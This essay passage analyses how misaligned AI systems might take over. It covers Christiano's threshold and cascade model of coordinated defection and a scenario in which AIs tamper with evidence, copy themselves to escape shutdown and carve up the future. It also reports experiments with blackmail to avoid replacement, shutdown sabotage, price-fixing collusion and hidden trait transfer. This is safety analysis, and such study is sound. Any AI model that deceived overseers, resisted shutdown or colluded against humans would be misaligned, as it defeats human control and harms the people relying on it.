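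Christiano thinks that even in the futures he is optimistic about, AI systems acting together could take over but have no motive to. He gives two reasons why they might have one. Developers often train a system by scoring the results of its actions, so it may adopt a high score as its goal. It could raise the score by flattering the people who grade it or hiding its errors, and in the extreme case by taking control so that nobody could ever lower the score. Or a system might have some unrelated goal and perform well in training only so that developers don't change that goal. Christiano puts the probability of such outcomes in the tens of percent, not near certainty.

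### A threshold example

Suppose 100 equally powerful AI systems would all prefer to be free of human control. Each can stay loyal or defect, meaning that it stops serving humans and tries to seize power. A takeover succeeds only if at least 40 defect. Each system values its present situation at 1 and keeps that value if it stays loyal, whether or not the takeover succeeds. Defectors get 5 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, because humans then shut them down.

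| | Fewer than 40 defect | 40 or more defect |
|---|---|---|
| This system stays loyal | 1 | 1 |
| This system defects | 0 | 5 |

A system that defects alone gives up 1 and gets 0, so none has a reason to go first. If 39 others have already defected, the next one gives up 1 and gets 5. Universal loyalty and universal defection are therefore both stable. If a system estimates that the takeover would succeed with probability p with its help, defecting is worth 5p on average. It will defect if 5p is greater than 1, so p must be above 20%.

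The systems' loyalty could collapse without any change in their goals. A war might distract the human operators so much that 15 defectors would be enough to succeed, instead of 40. Every system that noticed this would raise its estimate of p and expect the others to do the same.

Human revolts can work similarly. On 21 December 1989, the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu addressed a large crowd in Bucharest, and people began to boo. Many Romanians had hated the regime for years without knowing how many others would act. The army changed sides the next day, and soldiers shot Ceaușescu on Christmas Day.

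A cascade can also begin by accident. Suppose a power failure makes five of the 100 systems malfunction. Each of the other 95 joins only after it sees a certain number of defections. The first needs five, the next needs six, and so on up to 99. All 95 will join, one after another. If only four had malfunctioned, none of the others would have joined. If the system that needed 30 defections had been trustworthy, the cascade would have stopped at 30, too few for a takeover.

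So a few reliable systems in the right places could prevent a disaster. But real AI systems would be deployed as many copies of the same model. If a thousand copies were all waiting for the same signal, they would join at the same time, and could easily carry the cascade past a gap that would otherwise have stopped it.

### What could make systems fail together

Training a leading model costs far more than running another copy of it, so most organisations will use copies of a few models. Companies that train their own are likely to imitate methods that have already worked and to use existing models to help build new ones. A flaw in one model could therefore spread to competing models and later ones.

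Rival companies' models already have some failures in common. In 2025, Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers access to a fictional company's email. In one version of the test, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from five companies resorted to blackmail in most runs: Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in 96%, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The scenario left the models few other options, so we can't infer much about ordinary use from these rates.

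Elliot Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in ordinary mistakes when they compared more than 350 language models that year. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Shared errors make one model less likely to notice what another has missed, though models that share errors don't necessarily share goals.

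Misalignment might also spread after training. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* suggests that running systems could pass unwanted tendencies to each other through shared code or the internet, on purpose or by accident. Another 2025 experiment, on "subliminal learning", shows that models can pass on traits through seemingly unrelated data. Researchers gave a model a fondness for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on those lists. The second model then named owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The transfer generally failed when the two models were built on different base models, so variety among models may offer some protection.

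Correlation also weakens safety measures. Developers often use several at once, hoping that one will catch what another misses, but Dung and Mai point out that how well this works depends on how correlated the measures' failures are. If three measures each fail 10% of the time, independently, all three will fail together once in 1,000 cases. If half of each one's failures come from a shared cause, all three will fail together about 5% of the time, or 50 times as often.

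However, copies of a model might end up with different goals, because companies adapt one model to many jobs. Even identical copies could conflict if each one's goal involved only its own computer or score. Christiano says a system whose only goal was to control one machine for 30 seconds would probably cause a strange local failure, which would give its developers useful evidence.

### Rivals that make a deal

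The blog Astral Codex Ten, drawing partly on conversations with Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a future in which AI systems form factions according to their base model. If a model's deepest values come from its original training, all the copies of one company's model might act as a single group. With three to ten such groups, agreements among them would resemble treaties between countries, and humans would be at a disadvantage in the negotiations because they have billions of competing aims. If each copy had different values, the groups would be smaller and people might have more room to bargain.

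Steven Veld's January 2026 scenario for the AI Futures Project describes a case with three AIs. Agent-4, the misaligned model from *AI 2027*, expects its company, OpenBrain, to discover its goals, so it lets Chinese hackers steal its weights. The leading Chinese model, which is also misaligned, secretly examines Agent-4 and decides to cooperate with it. The two merge their operations so thoroughly that neither can seize power without the other. The improved Chinese model becomes Deep-2.

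A rival American company has an aligned model, Elara-3. The US government has Agent-4 and Elara-3 test each other, and each accuses the other of being misaligned. Elara-3 is right, but Agent-4 is cleverer and has tampered with the evidence, so the human scientists can't be sure. The President orders Agent-4 shut down anyway. By then, it has copies elsewhere, and it soon offers its services to dozens of governments that fear American domination, more than a dozen of which accept.

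The misaligned AIs gain control of weapons and encourage countries to threaten each other, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over. The United States has far more computing power, so Elara-3 will soon be much stronger than they are. After an Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre, they contact Elara-3 and propose a settlement in which humans keep Earth. Deep-2 gets half of the rest of the universe, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the remaining quarter for the United States and its allies. The three AIs build a fourth, Consensus-1, to enforce the agreement. Most governments think it will enforce only a treaty on AI development.

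Fighting would have given the misaligned AIs a 10% chance of winning everything, but bargaining gives them 75% of it for certain. They get so much because Elara-3 wants to prevent deaths and would rather accept a small share than risk losing everything. A tougher negotiator might have offered much less. Kokotajlo commented that the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or there might have been a world war. He found the events a bit too fast and too optimistic, but said that similar things happen quite often in the war games his team runs.

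Eli Lifland also helped choose the events and considers them at least plausible. He has separately suggested that a misaligned model could probably stay inside its company and bargain later, unless an aligned rival AI could prove that the model was misaligned. Veld's scenario shows how hard this could be to prove to people who understand less than either AI.

### Would rivalry protect people?

Veld thinks aligned AIs have two advantages. Humans will help the AI they trust, and the truth is easier to defend than a false story, because a false story has holes. But misaligned AIs can attack wherever attack is easier than defence, and they don't have to ask permission or obey the law.

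Even if every AI were misaligned, people could try to divide them by offering a large reward to any AI that informed on the others. Human governments have courts and contracts to make their promises believable, while AIs plotting to break every law would have more trouble trusting each other. But the AIs might all accuse one another, and people might not be able to tell which one was right. The AIs could also avoid the need for trust by building a joint successor like Consensus-1, whose design they could check but humans couldn't.

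History has examples of rival powers dividing up a weaker state and of their rivalry protecting one. Russia, Prussia and Austria were rivals, but between 1772 and 1795 they divided all of Poland among themselves, and it didn't become independent again until 1918. The Ottoman Empire lasted much longer than its weakness would suggest, partly because the European powers couldn't agree on how to divide it. When Russia put pressure on it in the 1850s, Britain and France went to war on its side. For rivalry to protect people in the same way, each AI would have to prefer leaving humans in control to letting another AI gain power.

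A reward for loyalty could help. *Astral Codex Ten* discusses an amnesty, in which any AI that admits to being misaligned gets something it wants, such as a million paperclips or its own data centre. Researchers could then study what went wrong and recall the other copies. In the threshold example, suppose loyal systems got 3 instead of 1 as long as humans stayed in charge. A system would then need to be about 43% confident of success before defecting, up from 20%. (It defects if 5p is greater than 3(1 − p) + p.)

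Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* focuses on AIs that have at most about a 1% chance of taking over, want things that take fairly few resources to provide, and have some basic trust that humans aren't lying to them. Kokotajlo's main worry about the amnesty is whether humans would honour it. AI systems have no legal rights, and a frightened public might not accept a misaligned AI living comfortably in a data centre. Once AIs could take over together, they would also have much less reason to accept the amnesty.

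It is also uncertain whether cooperative systems would remain common. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection would favour uncooperative ones. EleutherAI's *Dynamical Models of AI Governability*, which models competition between the two kinds mathematically, does not settle the question.

### Experiments on cooperation between AI agents

AI agents can already organise themselves against someone else's interests when doing so is profitable. In early 2026, the company Andon Labs had several models run competing vending-machine businesses in a simulation, with instructions to do whatever it took to make money. Although no one had suggested forming a cartel, Claude Opus 4.6 persuaded all three of its competitors to fix prices, at $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. At the same time, it cheated them by sending them to expensive suppliers and keeping the good ones secret.

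Price-fixing also requires much less trust than a takeover. Prices are visible, so each member can see whether the others are keeping to the agreement. If one member breaks it, the others lose a few sales, whereas an AI that joined a failed takeover would probably be unable to try again.

Other researchers have tested whether the presence of another AI affects how a model responds to a shutdown. The gentic.news article *After Survival* reports that models disabled a shutdown 31% of the time in an April 2026 Berkeley study when a peer model was present. It also reports that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged its own shutdown in 7 of 100 runs in an earlier Palisade Research test, despite explicit instructions to allow it. The two tests used different models and set-ups, so the difference isn't evidence that a peer's presence makes models more likely to resist shutdown. To show that models protect each other,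 researchers would need to compare the same model with and without a peer in danger.

The agents that reused each other's accounts in AISI's July 2026 incident were working on the same exercise, so cooperating helped them carry out their instructions. None of these experiments tests the central step in Christiano's story, in which systems with separate jobs work as intended for a long time and then abandon those jobs together.

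### Would small failures serve as warnings?

If many systems were misaligned, some would probably act too early. Suppose 1,000 systems each had an independent 1% chance per year of trying something reckless. People would see about ten attempts a year and could investigate them. If training cut the chance to 0.01%, a given year would have about a 90% chance of passing with no attempts. Such a year would look like success whether training had changed the systems' goals or only taught them to wait.

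When a system misbehaves, developers give it a low score. Christiano says the system might learn not to misbehave, or it might learn not to misbehave in ways that people will notice and punish. Both lessons fit the scores equally well, and he doesn't know which one a system would learn. If people keep punishing failures small enough to correct, the systems might learn to attempt only very large ones.

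Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker in Hell* makes a similar point in a parable. Demons plan to give ten million enslaved humans super-strength and full access to the demons' home, where the humans would outnumber them 1,000 to one. One demon isn't worried about a revolt, because the demons beat the humans after every mistake or escape attempt, and the humans have stopped trying to escape.

Developers could avoid some of this by not training against every failure they find. They could keep some tests separate from training, look for the cause inside the model, and check whether a fix also works in situations the model hasn't seen. This would be harder for a company whose customers wanted the problem fixed quickly.

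But a misaligned system that expected its developer to replace it soon might not wait, and its attempt could serve as a warning. Christiano thinks that if the danger is real, researchers have a very good chance of demonstrating it fairly convincingly in the laboratory, and that AI systems will very likely do some crazy things outside it. He would be surprised if anything as obvious as the takeover of a whole country came first.

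People might see a warning and disagree about what it means. Christiano said he would love it if developers gave up on language models the first time one threatened to murder someone's family, but he didn't expect them to. In 2026, OpenAI models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to cheat on a test. When Redwood Research published an essay connecting the incident to a possible takeover, one reader agreed that a system can do severe harm without a hidden long-term plan. But the reader objected to treating the incident as evidence for an eventual takeover, and noted that OpenAI had called its findings preliminary.

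## What forecasters say about the most likely route and why they disagree

Researchers have often estimated how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe, but have seldom compared estimates of how it would happen. The best attempt is an August 2020 survey by Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett, which predates ChatGPT by more than two years. They sent it to 135 prominent researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. Nobody appears to have repeated it.

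### The 2020 survey

Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked people to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option:

- **Superintelligence.** A single AI with goals hostile to humanity quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- **Influence-seeking AIs.** Training accidentally produces many AIs that seek influence, and they fail catastrophically once they are capable enough, as in part 2 of Christiano's *What failure looks like*.
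- **Easy-to-measure goals.** AIs pursue targets that are easy to measure instead of what people care about, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future, as in part 1.
- **War.** Humans fight a catastrophic war that would not have been catastrophic without developments in AI.
- **Misuse.** People deliberately use AI to cause a catastrophe outside such a war.

The five scenarios were nearly tied, each with a median answer between 10% and 12.5%. The median for "other" was 20%.

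Most respondents still thought some scenarios were much more likely than others, but they disagreed about which. Every option was given 70% or more by at least one respondent, and 64% of respondents gave three or more scenarios a probability of 10% or less. A quarter of respondents gave the superintelligence scenario 5% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more.

The medians can hide this disagreement. Suppose six people each give 70% to a different option and 6% to each of the other five. Every option then has a median of 6% and a mean of about 17%, so the options look equal although none of the six thinks they are. Answers in this example are on average 18 percentage points from the mean. In the survey, the equivalent figure ranged from 9 to 18 points, so the respondents disagreed a little less than these six people, but still a lot.

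Most respondents were also unsure of their own answers. Their median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (picked at random) to 6 (as certain as the odds on a fair die). They gave the highest median probability to "other", and most of the scenarios they described under that heading had no public write-up.

War and misuse aren't AI takeovers, and the median respondent gave the other three scenarios a combined 50%. By 2020, 69% of respondents said they considered the superintelligence scenario less likely than when they entered the field. Some may have lowered their estimate only because they had come to expect another catastrophe to happen first.

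The survey is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents hadn't seen AI agents attack real systems or AI do much of the research at an AI company, and *Gradual Disempowerment* hadn't come out yet. The scenarios also differ from the routes people discuss today. A takeover by a superintelligence would have counted towards the same answer whether it happened through hacking, building weapons or advising a president.

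### What later surveys measure

In the largest survey of AI researchers, the organisation AI Impacts asked 2,778 of them in late 2023 how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Half said 5% or more. The machine-learning researcher Tim van Erven, who took part and later regretted it, complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey had encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying a mechanism. Without a mechanism, the survey's results don't help compare routes.

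A newer study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), does compare different dangers. It consulted 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The experts estimated how much harm each of 24 kinds of risk would do by 2030. They thought that if organisations took no extra precautions, the chance of catastrophe would be highest for dangerous AI capabilities (21.5%) and for weapons and cyberattacks (21%), and about 17% for misaligned AI.

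These numbers don't measure the chance of a takeover. A catastrophe could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage. The categories also overlap. "Dangerous capabilities" includes deception, persuasion, hacking, weapons design and self-replication, whether the harm comes from criminals, misaligned AI or an accident. An AI that hacked its way to power would fit several categories, and the results don't show how much of any category's 17% or 21% involves AI ending up in charge.

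In February 2026, the organisers of a summit on existential risk surveyed the people who were going to attend, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in the field. Fifty-nine let the organisers publish their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause, was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

The organisers also asked where the field should put more resources. Forty-three of the 59 wanted more work on takeovers by humans using AI, while the average answer on misaligned AI takeover slightly favoured less. These answers reflect how neglected people think each risk is as much as how likely they think it is. Someone might think a misaligned AI is the greatest danger but that enough people are already working on it.

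*Solving the Right Problem*, a project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, deals most directly with routes. It is a systematic review of the ways researchers think AI could cause an existential catastrophe. In spring 2026 the team was still collecting documents, and it doesn't appear to have published results since. *Open internship position + call for collaborations on threat model-dependent alignment* says the team next wants researchers to agree on the main assumptions behind each route. It also argues that people working on alignment and governance often talk past each other because they have different routes in mind and don't say so.

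A finished catalogue would make such misunderstandings easier to spot. But it would show which routes people have written about, which is poor evidence of how likely those routes are. An earlier review by DeepMind's safety team, *Threat Model Literature Review*, led to a "consensus threat model", but the consensus was only within that team. The team judged each account by how much it helped in choosing alignment research, and warned readers not to treat those judgements as overall verdicts.

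### Who answers the surveys

Everyone in the 2020 survey worked in AI safety or governance, and people who think an AI takeover is impossible seldom choose those fields. The median estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe was about 10%, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, and individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Respondents all had to assume a catastrophe had happened, so they could answer the same question. But a person who gave it a 0.1% chance had to describe a world they considered very unlikely and might not have thought much about.

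Who is surveyed can affect the ranking of routes as well as the overall level of concern. Astral Codex Ten points out that people in government and policy gave somewhat more weight to war and misuse, while technical researchers gave more to AI that pursues the wrong goal. The difference was roughly 15% versus 10%. A survey with more policy experts would have produced slightly different averages, but individuals disagreed with each other far more than the two groups did.

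Estimates differ more when forecasters from outside the field are included. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median expert gave a 3% chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on shorter-term questions) gave 0.38%. Nobody knows whether skill at predicting next year's events carries over to a question like this. Saeri and colleagues warn that the experts they surveyed may be less well calibrated than superforecasters, and that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may worry more than those who don't.

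One critic of the 2026 summit survey thought the organisers had mostly invited people with similar views and then sent them widely read memos promoting work on human takeovers. The survey later found that this work was popular. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos, and that attendees had voted the memos up themselves.

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 experts, mostly academics, to try to explain why some worry about AI and others don't. Respondents tended towards one of two views. Some saw AI as a controllable tool, thought people could always switch it off, and considered catastrophic risks overstated. Others saw it as an agent that might develop drives of its own. The second group knew more about AI safety. Among respondents familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways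 of supervising AI more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. Being worried already might also lead people to read about AI safety. Familiarity with instrumental convergence accounted for only about 5% of the variation in whether people thought the risks overstated. Reading a short passage on AI risk barely changed participants' minds. Only about a tenth of the people Field invited replied, and only about ten of those were safety researchers.

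Field didn't ask about routes, but these two views probably affect which routes people take seriously. A person who thinks of AI as a tool has little reason to expect it to deceive its developers, but might well worry about economic competition or a coup. One respondent thought the real danger was slow damage to society, and that the biggest misconception about catastrophic risk was that it comes from rogue AI.

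People who agree that AI could become an agent with its own goals can still have very different views of how it would take over. Five disagreements explain much of the difference.

### How fast takeoff will be

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, changed his position on takeoff in 2026. Early in the year, he thought superintelligence was probably most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030.

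Mathematics was a major reason. In 2024 AI could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition, and in 2026 it solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. AI has improved fastest in the parts of mathematics where a computer can check the answer, and Patel argues that much of AI research can be checked in a similar way. If researchers change how a model learns, they can measure whether it has become better at predicting text it hasn't seen. They also don't need deep new theories, because much progress has come from persistently trying and combining existing ideas.

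The critic Cindy Wu replied that most of the difficulty lies in choosing a measure that a model can't cheat. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that there are many measures of general ability, such as how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never played. Patel also paid for a study of public training data and model designs since 2019. It found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs did, but that the data improved mainly because researchers found better ways to filter and generate it. That supports the idea that AI could automate this work too, but it's weaker evidence that AI would choose the right experiments, which Epoch AI found the models did poorly.

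Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is less convinced. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil and Kokotajlo discuss whether AI could greatly speed up its own development without more chips, perhaps fitting ten years of progress into six months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years, while Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. In the AI Futures model, this depends on how long M stays above β. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. The two forecasts will soon be easy to tell apart, because Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027, whereas Erdil expects AI that can beat any video game on the Steam store and robots that can fold laundry at about human speed.

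Christiano's forecast lies between theirs. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), an interview on 16 November, he put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if companies don't slow down. He thought the risk of a takeover in that year was "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers took no precautions that slowed them much. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) gives a single figure, which sounds more exact than Christiano's answer. Christiano had recently joined OpenAI's board but was speaking for himself.

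The route he described also differs from his earlier stories. As Häggström (2026) summarises it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, a swarm of AI agents gains control of the company that built them, copies itself outside, takes over internet infrastructure and overthrows the US government. In *What failure looks like* (2019), people first hand much of society over to AI, which could hardly happen within a year. If takeoff is fast, the most likely routes begin inside a company and rely on abilities that nobody else has. A slow takeoff leaves time for companies to automate their management, governments to become dependent on AI and factories to fill with robots.

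The summit survey fits this pattern. People who expected AI to be able to do more than 90% of jobs by 2032 leaned towards putting more resources into work on misaligned AI takeover, and people who expected it later leaned towards fewer.

But someone who doubts that takeoff will be fast might still think a takeover is most likely to follow a fast takeoff, because a fast takeoff is more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a takeover is 40% if takeoff is fast and 5% if it is slow. If a person gives fast takeoff a 15% chance, the probability of a fast takeoff that leads to a takeover is 6% (15% of 40%), and the probability of a slow one that does is 4.25% (85% of 5%). So 59% of their takeover risk comes from fast takeoff. The table shows how this share changes with their other estimates when the 40% is fixed.

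| Chance of takeover if takeoff is slow | Share from fast takeoff, if it has a 15% chance | Share from fast takeoff, if it has a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59% | 89% |
| 20% | 26% | 67% |

These percentages are made up, but they show that two people could agree about takeoff speed and still disagree about the most likely route. To resolve that disagreement, they would also have to agree on how dangerous a slow takeoff is. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (2026), the economist Noah Smith similarly questions whether AI safety discussions should center on whether an intelligence explosion is near.

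### One leading AI or several

Fast progress can turn a small lead into a large one. If AI fits ten years of progress into six months, a company one month behind its rival is 20 months behind at the old rate. A lead that large makes it more plausible that a single AI could overpower everyone, by building new weapons or by becoming the only adviser worth listening to. If several AIs remain about equal, a misaligned one has to deal with the others, which makes them more likely to bargain with each other or turn against humans together. Economic competition between rivals also becomes a greater danger.

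Theft could suddenly change the number of leading AIs. Christiano worries that AI companies' security is too weak to stop China or someone else from stealing a superintelligence, or the methods for building one. He told Patel that after such a theft, the company that was robbed would find it very hard to slow down, even if its own model was behaving alarmingly.

The thief would have a copy of the same model, though, so people could not rely on one copy to restrain the other. Much of the disagreement about "one or many" is over whether copies of a model would act together, and the experiments so far provide little evidence on that.

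### Whether training removes bad behaviour

When developers catch a model misbehaving, they can train it to stop, and optimists think this mostly works. At the 2026 summit, some attendees believed developers had already greatly reduced the worrying behaviour seen in models trained by trial and error. Others thought current models were still significantly misaligned, which would be extremely dangerous in more capable models.

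*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) sets out the view held at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works, that a superintelligence would very likely pursue the wrong goals and that building one with anything like today's methods would probably end in human extinction. Christiano is less certain. He told Patel that fixing cheating and building better graders should help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control a superintelligence. Several together might do better, unless they all failed for the same reason, but people would still need to know which one to trust.

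Erdil and Kokotajlo also disagreed about how much to infer from current AIs, which Patel describes as mostly "pretty nice". Their behavior is somewhat reassuring, but current models can't take over, so we haven't seen how a model behaves when it could. Patel's argument about AI research gives another reason for concern. If AI improves fastest where a computer can check the result, it may get better at research before it becomes more trustworthy, because developers have no equally reliable test of a model's motives.

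The likeliest route depends on how training fails:

- If training only teaches models to hide their goals, a takeover from inside an AI company or by many deployed systems becomes more likely, because both depend on models that seem trustworthy for a long time.
- If it leaves models visibly unreliable, people will probably trust them less, and a model that expects its developer to replace it has more reason to escape.
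- If it produces models that are honest but devoted to a poor target, such as profit or user approval, the greatest danger may be gradual loss of control.
- If it works completely, humans could still use AI to seize power, or could give up control through competition, but no misaligned AI would be behind it.

### How far thinking can replace experiments

Bensinger and colleagues point out that AI has often passed quickly from human level to far beyond it. In about a year, AI went from never beating a professional at the board game Go to never losing to one. An AI that improved as quickly at engineering might soon have weapons that nobody could defend against.

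Go is an unusually favourable case because a computer can simulate it perfectly and easily play millions of games against itself. If new technology instead requires long series of physical experiments, an AI is less likely to start with weapons and robots, and would do better to rely on persuasion, hacking or the trust of officials. It could still get access to laboratories and factories later by persuading people to build them.

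Physical limits don't rule out a fast takeover, though. Christiano argues that an AI trained entirely in a data centre could be so capable that humans would have very little chance of controlling it. Patel reports that Christiano also expects such systems to learn well from real experience once they have access to it. Someone who agrees may expect the need for experiments to cause only a short delay. Some attendees at the 2026 summit gave physical limits more weight, at least for ordinary work. They said they would have given earlier forecasts if the question had covered only jobs done on a computer, and one put the difference at one to three years.

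### How institutions respond

Governments and companies could stop some routes much more easily than others. They can see robot factories and mass unemployment, and would probably have years to respond. Deception inside a company's research department is much harder to see. So someone who trusts institutions to deal with obvious problems should consider the fast and hidden routes relatively more likely, while someone who expects institutions to fail can imagine humans losing control even through a visible route.

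Christiano doesn't expect AI companies to do well in a fast takeoff. He thinks their risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for them to notice when things start to go wrong. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), Mowshowitz agrees that people would probably notice too late if companies pressed ahead quickly. Christiano wants companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research from theft. Erdil thinks it's too early for a pause, but he and Kokotajlo agreed that the world needs a realistic plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it is going to need a treaty.

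The experts in the Delphi study expected even modest measures to help. When they assumed that governments and organisations would make practical, affordable efforts, their estimate fell from about 17% to 9% for misaligned AI, and from 17% to 7% for racing between companies or countries. The concentration of power seemed harder to fix, and their estimate for it fell only from 18% to 11%. Saeri and colleagues admit that they described these efforts so briefly that the experts may have imagined quite different policies.

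Attempts to reduce the risk can also open a new route to takeover. If a government takes control of AI development to make it safer, it may put the most powerful systems under a few officials and their AI advisers, as in the story of Nathan Reeves.

### Doubts about every route

Some experts think none of the routes will lead to a takeover. The AI scientist Yann LeCun has put the chance of an AI catastrophe below 1%, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has put it at 99%. LeCun could accept almost any route as the most likely one and still think none of them matters much.

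*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2026) sorts the reasons for expecting humanity to survive into four groups. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming extremely powerful, or people might ban the research needed to get there. If AI does become extremely powerful, its goals might not lead it to destroy us, or people might reliably detect and disable the systems whose goals would.

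Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, gives a moderate version of the first reason in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (2026). He expects AI to become superhuman within a few years at the engineering needed to run large experiments. This would make research much easier, but he doesn't think it would make the models dramatically different in nature.

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail, so the total risk can be small even if each story is quite doubtful. If the failures are independent, all four stories fail about 6% of the time when each has a 50% chance of failing, and about 66% of the time when each has a 90% chance. The failures are unlikely to be independent, since fierce competition between countries could both prevent a ban and weaken the effort to detect dangerous systems.

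Something that prevents one of the four stories may not prevent another. A permanent ban on powerful AI would block nearly all the routes. If Lambert is right, an AI will probably never design weapons far beyond human understanding, but companies could still hand their decisions to AI that is merely cheap and competent. Detecting hostile systems would help a lot against a model like Agent-4 but little against the production web, where every company's AI could pass a test for hostile intent.

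## Why the moves of a more capable opponent are hard to predict

Even if everyone agreed about how fast takeoff would be, how well training works and how governments would respond, they might still not know which route a misaligned AI would take. The AI would choose the route, and it might be better at choosing than they are.

Vernor Vinge met this problem as a young science-fiction writer, when he tried to write about the first human with amplified intelligence. The editor John Campbell rejected the story and told him that nobody could write it. An author can't give a brilliant character a better plan than any the author can think of.

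In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. Anyone who could have predicted Deep Blue's moves could also have beaten Kasparov by playing them. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't play nearly that well, so they couldn't have predicted its moves. *Vinge's Principle*, an entry in Arbital's online guide to AI alignment, states the general rule that where perfect play is out of reach, less intelligent agents can't predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones.

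Yampolskiy (2019) argues by contradiction in *Unpredictability of AI* that no person can accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. If a person could, they could make the same decisions and would be just as intelligent, but a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person.

The proof rules out only complete prediction, and Yampolskiy accepts that people could still do better than chance. But partial success may not help much. A spectator who guessed each of Deep Blue's moves with 90% accuracy would get every move right in a 40-move game less than 2% of the time, and the missed moves might well be the ones that decided the game.

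People could find Deep Blue's next move by working through its program with pencil and paper, as a reader of the Arbital entry objected. But Deep Blue examined up to 200 million positions a second, so a person examining one position a second would need more than six years to reproduce one second of its work. Developers can predict an AI's moves faster by running a copy and watching what it does, but the copy would have to face the same situation and not detect that it was being tested.

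People can still predict who will win. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, on their book's website. They couldn't predict where it would move against them, but they would be sure of losing. This is an example of Vingean uncertainty, which means being less sure of a smarter agent's next move but more sure of the result it will achieve.

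You can expect to lose to Deep Blue without being able to predict its moves. Suppose that before each of its moves you wrote down how likely you thought every legal move was, and a second machine picked its moves at random using your probabilities. On any single turn, you would give each move the same probability for both machines, but you would expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat the other one. If Deep Blue made a move you had given a 2% chance, you would suspect that the move was better than you had thought, whereas if the random machine made it, you would assume it was a blunder.

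### When the chess comparison applies

The comparison works only if people know the opponent's goal. Deep Blue's programmers built it to win at chess, but nobody would have chosen a misaligned AI's goals, and it's possible that nobody would know them. Instrumental convergence is a partial substitute for knowing the goal. Yampolskiy quotes an example about an alien machine full of metal pipes and superconducting cables. We could guess that the cables were an efficient way to move electricity without knowing what the electricity was for. Similarly, people might expect an AI to gather computing power and avoid being switched off, whatever its final goal. Thorstad and Tarsney argue, though, that this is a less reliable guide than knowing the goal.

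Chess also has just two players, and one can win only if the other loses. A conflict over AI could involve several AIs and many governments with partly shared interests, and some of the AIs might settle for much less than control of the world.

The gap in ability also has to be large. Chess ratings show how large. If one player is rated D points above another, the stronger player's expected score, counting a draw as half a win, is:

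1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 50 Elo points gives an expected score of 57%, 200 points gives 76%, and 800 points gives 99%. Against an opponent only 50 points better, people could predict neither the moves nor the result. The same would be true of an AI slightly better than people at strategy, so its first attempts to gain power might be harder to forecast than those of a superintelligence.

Finally, the contest has to be too complicated for anyone to play perfectly. A superintelligence could do no better than draw at noughts and crosses against a person who knew the basic strategy. But Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* warns that even this game would no longer be simple if the machine could use its own circuits as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. Everything an AI runs on is part of the real world, which is much more complicated than any board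 game.

The same entry points out that a system can be unpredictable without being more capable than people. It might search among options that people find hard to think about and still be less capable overall. A surprising action by an AI is therefore weak evidence that it is more capable than its developers.

### Using facts that people don't know

In chess, both players know the rules, so even a brilliant move is one the loser could have made and can usually understand afterwards. But an AI might also know things about the world that people don't.

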